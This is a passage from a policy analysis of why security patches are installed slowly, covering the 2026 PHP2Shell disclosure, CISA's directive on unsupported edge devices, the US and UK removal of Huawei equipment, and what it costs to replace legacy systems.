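The median, by contrast, may understate how long fixes take. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, they never reached half, so the 43 days must either cover only completed fixes or count something smaller, such as individual machines. If it covers only completed fixes, the slow firewall owner in the earlier calculations, who took 43 days, was faster than typical.

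The sample probably also makes owners look more careful about patching than they are. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymised records on KEV flaws, covering four editions of the DBIR. Organisations that pay for software to find their unpatched machines are likely to be more careful than those that don't. Qualys profits if readers conclude that they need such software.

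The fall from 38% to 26% may reflect a growing number of flaws rather than less work by owners. The median organisation had 11 KEV flaws to patch in the earlier year and about 50% more in 2025, or roughly 16. At those rates, it would have fixed about four flaws in each year, while the number left over rose from about seven to twelve. This is a rough estimate, because the percentages cover all the organisations together. Information Security Buzz also reports signs in Verizon's data that organisations are reaching the limit of what they can handle.

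Most of this happened before the recent advances in AI. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), Verizon's breach data cover November 2024 to October 2025, so they end months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) reports that exploited flaws were already the most common way for attackers to get in, at 31%, compared with 13% for stolen passwords. AI is adding work for organisations that had already fallen behind.

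These totals combine flaws in everything from browsers to firewalls, so they don't measure how fast owners patch edge devices. Owners probably patch edge devices more slowly than laptops, because restarting a firewall can disconnect a whole office.

### Why installation is slow, and what automation can do

Suppose a vendor releases a firewall patch on a Monday. The owner first has to know that the firewall exists, and may not if the person who installed it left years ago. An engineer then spends three days testing the patch, managers approve it at their weekly meeting, and the team installs it during the next monthly maintenance window. Each step is reasonable, but together they can easily take more than a month.

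Companies test updates because updates sometimes break things. Lbath and colleagues cite a study of automated security updates to the components that software projects depend on. Projects accepted 65% of the updates, and 3% of the updates stopped the software from building. At that rate, a company that installs 200 updates a month would have about six failures a month. A company that has lost a day's sales to a bad update will probably test the next one more carefully.

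Automatic updates remove much of the delay. In another study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates, which install without asking the user, patched half of the vulnerable computers in 27 days, compared with 41 days for manual updates. But 27 days is still a long time if attackers have an exploit on the first day. The data are more than a decade old, and managed services have improved since. Windows Autopatch now takes about a week to reach 90% of an organisation's devices.

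Much of that improvement comes from somebody setting a schedule and forcing restarts. This is harder with a firewall or a plant controller, because restarting it interrupts the work it supports.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, together known as PHP2Shell, tested every stage of this process at once. They could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. PHP runs roughly 70% of websites, and the flaws affected every version since 5.4, according to Reput.io's *Reputation Radar #17* (2026).

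Calif, a security firm auditing PHP under OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme, reported the first flaw on 11 August. Another security company, Wiz, followed on 24 August, and on 18 September OpenAI independently reported the same root cause and more ways to attack it. Moussouris (2026) points out in *PHP2Shell* that each new finder raises the odds of a leak, because more people know the secret.

Even more people could have found the flaws themselves. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software distributor Chainguard, said that after a researcher hinted at an upcoming PHP bug, his engineers found the flaws in one night using a frontier model. Moussouris argues that a hint can reveal as much to skilled people as a full disclosure.

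Someone outside the group seems to have known about the flaws by 17 October, when one of Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit them. Amazon could not tell how the attacker had learned of them, according to a statement quoted in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026). On 20 October the CVE numbers leaked. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October, and about half an hour later Calif posted a video of its exploit by mistake. Amazon had recorded further attempts from 02:00 UTC that day, apparently by several attackers.

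At 07:41 UTC that morning, more than six hours early, Chainguard published software containing the fix, which it had received in confidence. Lorenc defended this by saying that attackers were already using exploits. The PHP Foundation, which funds PHP's development, objected and said its team had found no working public exploit. Amazon's record partly supports Lorenc, although Amazon wasn't sure that any of the attempts would have worked on a real system. But the Foundation seems to have the better argument. The early release protected Chainguard's customers six hours sooner, but it gave attackers a patch to study while everyone else had nothing to install.

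PHP's developers released the fix 71 days after the first report, within the customary 90 days. They had to find every place in the code with the same faulty pattern, because missing one would have meant another emergency release. They could set aside other work because the Foundation pays them full time, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). Many open-source projects have no full-time paid developers, which may help explain why Patch the Planet's other reports have fared much worse.

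Getting the fix onto servers took more steps. The PHP project publishes source code, but most servers run packages from distributors such as Debian, Ubuntu and Red Hat, or ready-made software images built on those packages. Each distributor has to prepare its own update before the next one can use it, so PHP's team gave distributors the patch in advance. The team also worked with companies such as Cloudflare, which filter traffic to websites, so they could block attacks on sites whose owners were slow to update.

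Centralised hosting also helped, because a host could protect customers who had not heard of the flaw. DreamHost, a web host, had applied the fix across its whole network by 22 October, according to a notice that Tsai quotes.

Old software was a bigger problem. Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that PHP's official fixes covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but many servers run outdated versions. Because the flaws were so severe, PHP's team also helped coordinate backports for versions it no longer supports. Unsupported software can therefore still get a fix in an emergency if enough people depend on it, but an obscure router is unlikely to get one.

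The attacks did less damage than many people feared. Decoy servers recorded successful code execution against PHP 8.4.26, one release behind the fixed version, so even an owner who was normally up to date was at risk. But Wiz saw only a limited number of attempts, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no sign of large-scale attacks. One explanation that Tsai relays is that the exploit must reach the same slot on a server repeatedly, which is difficult when other visitors are using it. If so, the exploit's unreliability helped patching limit the damage, and AI is getting better at making such exploits reliable.

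Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reports that attackers struck targets in four countries, then compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government. If a firewall has PHP built into its software, the owner usually has to wait for the manufacturer to pass on the fix.

CISA gave federal agencies until Thursday 29 October to deal with the PHP flaws, and it was still unclear how many attacks had succeeded, according to *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The deadline fell eight days after the patch and twelve days after the first known attempt to exploit the flaws, so an agency could meet it and still have been open to attack for more than a week. Even an agency that patched immediately would have been exposed for the four days before the patch was released.

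### What a clearinghouse can fix

The US government hopes better coordination will help. Its AI vulnerability clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, follows President Trump's June executive order. *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts thought the government's promises for Gold Eagle were overblown, but they also thought it could help organisations decide what to patch or mitigate first.

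The data on fixes support both halves of that judgement. If Gold Eagle mainly finds more flaws, it will lengthen queues that maintainers already can't clear. It could be more useful if it merged duplicate reports, such as the three about PHP, and checked reports before passing them on. Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review, patches and backports than on finding more flaws, which would be a sensible rule for Gold Eagle too.

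Coordination adds a security risk, because a clearinghouse that collects unpatched flaws is one more party that could leak them and a very attractive target for spies. It also cannot restart a company's firewall or write firmware for a manufacturer that has closed.

Help with prioritizing flaws is still valuable, because there are now too many for anyone to read about them all. Geller (2026) reports in *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* that at the end of September, as part of its move to ranking by risk, CISA stopped publishing its weekly list of new flaws, which it had published since 2004. At October's rate of disclosure, each list would have had about 3,800 entries.

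### Has patching collapsed?

If "collapse" means that vendors no longer produce fixes in time, the evidence is against it for large vendors. Chrome's fixes now come faster, and the Zero Day Initiative's yearly median has stayed within its 120-day deadline. A full year with a median above that would be a serious warning, but one partial quarter at 148 days isn't enough. The word better describes open-source projects that receive reports in bulk, though even before AI was involved, most of syzbot's reports were still unfixed after 90 days.

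Prompt patching still protects the people who do it, so there has been no collapse in that sense either. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, about three-quarters of newly exploited flaws had no known attack by the day they were published, so owners of supported products often still had some time to act. The PHP case shows how this could change, because attacks began before the patch and AI made it harder to keep the flaw secret.

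The strongest case that AI-accelerated exploit discovery forces retirement concerns owners who fall further behind each year. Their backlog of known exploited flaws is growing, and their best first-week performance has hardly improved. But their problem is limited capacity rather than a failure of patching itself, so they have options other than retirement. They can reduce the load by ranking flaws and taking machines off the internet, or raise their capacity with automatic updates and managed hosting.

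Whether replacing old equipment gets fixes installed sooner depends on how the new equipment is updated. A new firewall that updates itself reduces the work of an overstretched team, but one that needs manual testing and a monthly maintenance window has to wait its turn with the other machines.

The number of disclosed flaws more than doubled in 2026, after Verizon's figures end. That increase may have a limited effect on owners, because the number of flaws newly known to be under attack has grown much more slowly. But if the number of KEV flaws each organisation faces rises by another half and it still fully fixes about four, the share it fixes will fall to around 17%.

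## Who can be compelled to replace equipment, and at what cost

Many organisations that fall behind on patching will also put off replacing old equipment, and governments can order only some of them to replace it. In the United States, the legal authority behind BOD 26-02 covers federal civilian agencies and almost no one else.

### The reach of a federal directive

Under the U.S. Code, such a directive can bind only a federal agency. A state tax office, a power company or a household can keep the same router that a federal agency has to remove.

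BOD 26-02's exemptions for national security, defence and intelligence systems also come from statute. Section 3553 of Title 44 of the U.S. Code exempts a defence or intelligence system only if its compromise would have "a debilitating impact" on the mission. An ordinary payroll system isn't a national security system just because it supports a military mission, but it could still be exempt if a break-in would cripple the Defense Department's work.

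The section sets no fines, but OMB can use its powers under a separate law, such as adjusting an agency's technology budget. A cut would make little sense if the agency missed a deadline because it couldn't afford new firewalls. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent, can also search civilian agencies' systems for flaws without telling them first, so it could find an old VPN gateway that an agency had left out of its inventory.

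Emergency directives are faster but come with more conditions. The department must choose "the least intrusive means possible" and keep each directive in force for the shortest time practicable. CISA could use this power to disconnect particular Cisco firewalls during an attack, but it would be a poor legal basis for a permanent ban on unsupported equipment.

### Orders for everyone else

Several regulators have power over private owners, though Congress didn't design most of those powers for retiring old equipment. The Transportation Security Administration can issue security directives to pipeline and rail companies, and has used them since 2021 to impose cybersecurity rules on pipelines. It could probably also use them to set a deadline for removing unsupported edge devices.

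The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the electricity industry's standards body to write a new reliability standard, and a utility that seriously violates a standard can be fined more than $1 million a day. The existing patching standard lets a utility adopt a mitigation plan instead of installing a patch, so requiring utilities to remove equipment would be a big change.

Water systems are harder to regulate. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to check cybersecurity when they inspected water systems. States and water associations challenged this in court, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October. The EPA would have even more trouble requiring water systems to replace equipment.

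European authorities have broader power under the NIS2 directive, the EU's main law on the security of essential services. They can give binding instructions to companies in sectors such as energy, health and transport. The maximum fine for the most important companies must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An authority could order a hospital to remove an unsupported firewall without needing a new law on old equipment.

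No US regulator has a similar power over households. The FCC can keep new router models off the market, but it can't readily order people to stop using old ones.

### What is known about compliance with BOD 26-02

Agencies had to report their unsupported devices to CISA by 5 May 2026. CISA has not published the results, and there are no public figures on how many devices agencies have removed since, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are on course for the first removal deadline in February 2027.

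Inspectors general, who audit their own agencies, won't fill the gap soon. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) came out ten weeks after the May deadline but covers fiscal 2025, which ended four months before CISA issued the directive. The Department of Veterans Affairs Office of Inspector General's *Federal Information Security Modernization Act Audit for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) has the same lag. If the next audits keep to this schedule, they will appear around July 2027, five months after the February deadline.

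The best available clue is how agencies handled a similar duty. OMB told them to complete inventories of their networked devices, including Internet of Things devices and operational technology, by September 2024. GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026) checked 22 civilian agencies two years after that deadline. Fifteen had an inventory, 11 were keeping it up to date and 10 had recorded all the required details, such as software versions. Only seven had done all three.

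This is a bad sign for BOD 26-02, because an agency can't remove a device it doesn't know it has. But the two duties cover different equipment, and a firewall may be easier to track than a sensor in a ventilation system. OMB had also left agencies without a clear timetable by failing to issue updated guidance for fiscal 2026, whereas BOD 26-02 has dates and an agency assigned to monitor them.

This monitoring may be difficult for CISA. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency is rebuilding after staffing cuts and has scheduled a yearlong review of its capabilities. Both of the directive's removal deadlines fall within that year.

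### The US removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment

The closest US precedent for ordering private companies to remove equipment is "rip and replace", a programme to get Huawei and ZTE equipment out of telecom networks. The US government regards the two Chinese companies as a national security risk. Under a 2020 law, the FCC reimburses carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of the equipment. Most of the projects belong to carriers with two million customers or fewer.

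The FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026) gives most of the programme's history:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Congress provided $1.9 billion |
| After applications closed | The FCC approved cost estimates of $4.98 billion, leaving a shortfall of $3.08 billion |
| December 2024 | Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion |
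| 8 May 2025 | The FCC began distributing the extra money and gave small carriers one year to finish |
| 8 May 2026 | The year ended |
| 15 June 2026 | Carriers had certified that removal was complete for 53 of 126 projects |

Before the loan, carriers received only about 39.5% of their approved costs, according to the FCC (2026). A carrier with a $10 million project would have received $3.95 million from the government and had to find the other $6 million or so itself or leave the equipment running. The FCC repaid the loan in September 2026, after an auction of radio spectrum raised $3.57 billion. By then, the distrusted equipment had stayed in many networks for years.

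Full funding helped, but it is hard to tell how much. Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) compares the 53 finished projects with 13 in December 2025, which would be a fourfold increase in six months. But *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions*, also from Broadband Breakfast, describes those 13 as having started closeout, the paperwork that follows removal. The FCC counted 22 projects that had started closeout by June, so the comparable rise is from 13 to 22.

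Carriers had some problems that money didn't solve. In the latest round of updates to the FCC, about 35% of carriers reported trouble getting replacement equipment, up from 17% six months earlier. The share reporting labour shortages rose from 9% to 15%, and about 11% reported trouble with permits or site access. Some of the increase may be because carriers stop filing updates once they finish, which leaves a larger share of difficult projects in the later figures.

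The FCC's *Streamlined Resolution of Requests* (2026) gives examples of these delays. Country Wireless, in northern Wisconsin, had five towers left to work on, but their owner allowed only certified crews. The crew it had booked withdrew, and the next one wasn't available until after the deadline. NfinityLink Communications bought core network equipment that didn't support the software protocols it needed, then faced a wait of up to 12 months for replacements. It blamed the shortage on data centre construction. If that is right, the AI boom is making equipment harder to replace while adding to the reasons for replacing it. A ransomware attack delayed NfinityLink by another six weeks.

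The FCC has been fairly flexible about deadlines. It granted 26 extensions in May and expected to grant no more, but in September it gave four carriers extra time, one of them until March 2027. Most other small carriers that hadn't finished had until 8 November. The FCC rejected two applicants' requests in March, including one from a Texas school district, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Rejects Rip-And-Replace Extension Requests* (2026).

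A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't correct the problem must repay everything it received, and the FCC can bar it from other subsidies. Actual penalties have been small. The FCC proposed a $14,000 fine for a company that refused to let inspectors into two premises. A Utah provider agreed to pay $11,000 because it couldn't confirm that it had properly destroyed its old equipment, according to Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear*.

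### Britain's longer timetable

Britain gave its telecom operators more time and no compensation. In July 2020 the government announced that operators would have to stop buying Huawei 5G equipment after that year and remove what they had by the end of 2027. Oliver Dowden, then the minister responsible, told Parliament that this and earlier restrictions would delay the 5G rollout by two to three years and cost up to £2 billion.

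The legal power came later, in the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, which let ministers issue binding directions about particular suppliers, with fines of up to 10% of turnover or £100,000 a day. In October 2022 ministers sent one to 35 operators. It kept the 2027 date but extended the deadline for the core of the network, where the most sensitive functions are, from January 2023 to December 2023. BT still missed that deadline for some of its older mobile services.

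Seven years is long enough for an operator to replace much of its equipment when it would have done so anyway. That makes the order much cheaper per year than it would be with a one-year deadline, which may explain why Britain could leave operators to pay. Britain's operators are also larger than most of the US carriers in the rip-and-replace program, so they could absorb the cost more easily. But the longer deadline keeps equipment the government considers dangerous in use for longer.

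### What carries over to old equipment

Both programmes targeted suppliers that governments distrusted, whatever the age of the equipment. A patch can't resolve a government's suspicion that a supplier is hostile. The vendor of an old firewall, however, might agree to extend support, so an order to retire it can reasonably allow more exceptions. Support played a slightly larger part in Britain's decision than in the American one, because British officials worried that US sanctions would disrupt Huawei's chip supply and make its future products harder to secure.

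Rip and replace was also harder than swapping an edge device. A carrier had to rebuild its radio network while customers were using it, often with crews climbing towers, whereas an engineer can replace one firewall overnight. The program's delays therefore probably overstate how long it takes to remove a single router, but they may be a good guide to how long it takes to replace a hospital's or a utility's main systems.

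Unsupported routers in small firms and homes would be harder to find and remove than the equipment in these programmes. The FCC was dealing with 126 projects whose owners had applied for money and described their equipment. Nobody has a similar list of unsupported routers, and many owners don't know that they have one.

The carriers' experience with funding does apply to agencies. Congress initially provided less than 40% of the cost of removal and took four years to cover the rest. BOD 26-02 can't provide money because only Congress can, so agencies have to pay from their own budgets. If CISA's list of devices turns out to be incomplete, the bill will grow as it did for the carriers.

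### The federal legacy bill

In its 2025 report on legacy systems, the GAO put federal IT spending at more than $100 billion a year, with about 80% going to operating and maintaining existing systems. That 80% includes the cost of running new systems, though people often quote it as the cost of old technology. Replacing every old system would save only part of it, and agencies would then have to maintain the replacements.

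Agencies put off replacement because they have little money for it. If $80 billion of every $100 billion keeps existing systems running, $20 billion is left for everything new. An agency replacing a tax or benefits system also has to pay for the old and new systems at once, often for years.

The Technology Modernization Fund is meant to help federal agencies pay for modernisation projects outside the normal budget cycle, and they repay some of the money. Congress put $1 billion into it in 2021, about 1% of one year's federal technology spending, then let its authority to make new awards lapse in December 2025. An agency facing a fixed removal date can't rely on the fund, because Congress may let it lapse.

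### When an order is worth its cost

The full cost of the Office of Personnel Management breach discovered in 2015 should not be counted as a saving from removing unsupported routers. Congressional investigators found that the attackers had used a contractor's stolen login details, so removal might not have stopped them. Supporters of removal often cite famous breaches, and GovCIO Media & Research's *CISA Tells Agencies to Remove These Vulnerable Edge Devices* cites this one, which affected more than 21.5 million people.

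A fairer question is how much a replacement would have to reduce the risk of a breach to pay for itself. IBM's 2025 survey of breached organisations put the average cost of a breach at about $4.4 million. The other figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Replacement | Total cost | Years of use | Cost per year | Cut in yearly breach risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
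| Office firewall | $15,000 | 5 | $3,000 | 0.07 percentage points |
| Production-line computer, during planned maintenance | $50,000 | 10 | $5,000 | 0.11 percentage points |
| Same computer, with a forced five-day shutdown | $10.05 million | 10 | about $1 million | 23 percentage points |
| Core administrative system | $40 million | 10 | $4 million | 91 percentage points |

The firewall is clearly worth replacing, even without AI-accelerated exploit discovery. If it has a 1% chance each year of letting in an attacker who causes an average breach, and replacing it halves that chance, spending $3,000 saves the organisation about $22,000 a year in expected losses. AI strengthens the case if it makes the old firewall easier to break into.

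Replacing the production line's computer by a fixed date could cost 200 times as much as replacing it at the next planned shutdown. A regulator that wants to cover industrial equipment should therefore probably tie its deadline to the maintenance schedule and require the equipment to be isolated until then.

Breach costs alone would almost never justify replacing the core system. The agency might still want to replace it because its programmers are retiring, or because a failure would stop benefit payments. A breach of a national tax database could also cost far more than $4.4 million. But an order to replace all old systems would include many for which isolation is better value.

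The table leaves out some problems with replacing equipment quickly. When many owners have to buy at once, prices rise and delivery slows, as some of the carriers found. NfinityLink received defective power equipment and waited eight months for working replacements. Removal also creates waste, since much of the discarded equipment still works, and owners who sell it pass the risk on to the buyer.

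Government policy can make shortages worse. The FCC's ban on new foreign-made routers limits what companies can bring to market, and Law360's *FCC Grants ISP Biz Waiver On Router Hardware For 1 Year* reports that cable providers needed a waiver to modify the foreign-made routers they already used. An order to replace millions of old routers would face the same restrictions.

### Subsidies, insurance and disconnection

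Governments can pay for removal where they can't or don't want to order it. Replacing 100,000 old routers at $100 each would cost $10 million, about 0.2% of the approved costs of rip and replace. Paying would suit households particularly well, because the owner of an old router gains little directly from replacing it, even if preventing criminals from attacking other people through it is worth more than $100.

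Subsidies can also encourage delay. An owner who expects the government to pay next year has a good reason to wait, and owners who replaced their equipment promptly get nothing. Limiting the money to households, small utilities and poorer hospitals would reduce this problem, since many of them wouldn't have bought a replacement anyway.

In September 2026, the US agency CISA ended six free cybersecurity assessments for operators of critical infrastructure, partly because of its workload (Geller, 2026, *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators*). A small water company that can't afford a consultant may now find it harder to learn which of its devices need replacing, and an order to remove them would be of little use if the company couldn't identify them.

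Insurers can charge more to cover a company with an unsupported VPN gateway, or refuse to pay for a break-in through it. Some have data they can use to set these terms. Coalition, a cyber insurer, reported that customers with internet-exposed Cisco ASA firewalls were nearly five times as likely to make a claim in 2023. That figure doesn't separate supported devices from unsupported ones, and companies with exposed firewalls may differ in other ways. Insurance also doesn't affect owners who don't buy it, including most households and many small firms. A company that has forgotten about a device may not expect its insurer to refuse a claim over it.

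Internet providers can reach households most directly, because they can cut off a connection. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Orçun Çetin and colleagues tested a milder measure with a Dutch provider. The provider put customers whose devices were infected with Mirai malware into a "walled garden", where they could reach only a few websites and instructions for removing the infection. Within 14 days, 92% of the infections were gone. Emailing customers instead worked no better than doing nothing.

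This is encouraging, but Mirai disappears when the owner restarts the device, so most customers could solve the problem for free. Fewer would comply if they had to buy a new router. The provider also acted on evidence of infection, which it could detect from outside, but it may not be able to tell which model of router a customer owns, let alone whether the manufacturer still supports it.

Cutting people off can also do serious harm, because many use their internet connection to work, see a doctor or call an ambulance. A provider could reduce that risk by supplying a replacement before it disconnects the old router. The US model law on end-of-life disclosure would require much the same for routers that came from the provider. The provider could recover the cost through the monthly bill.
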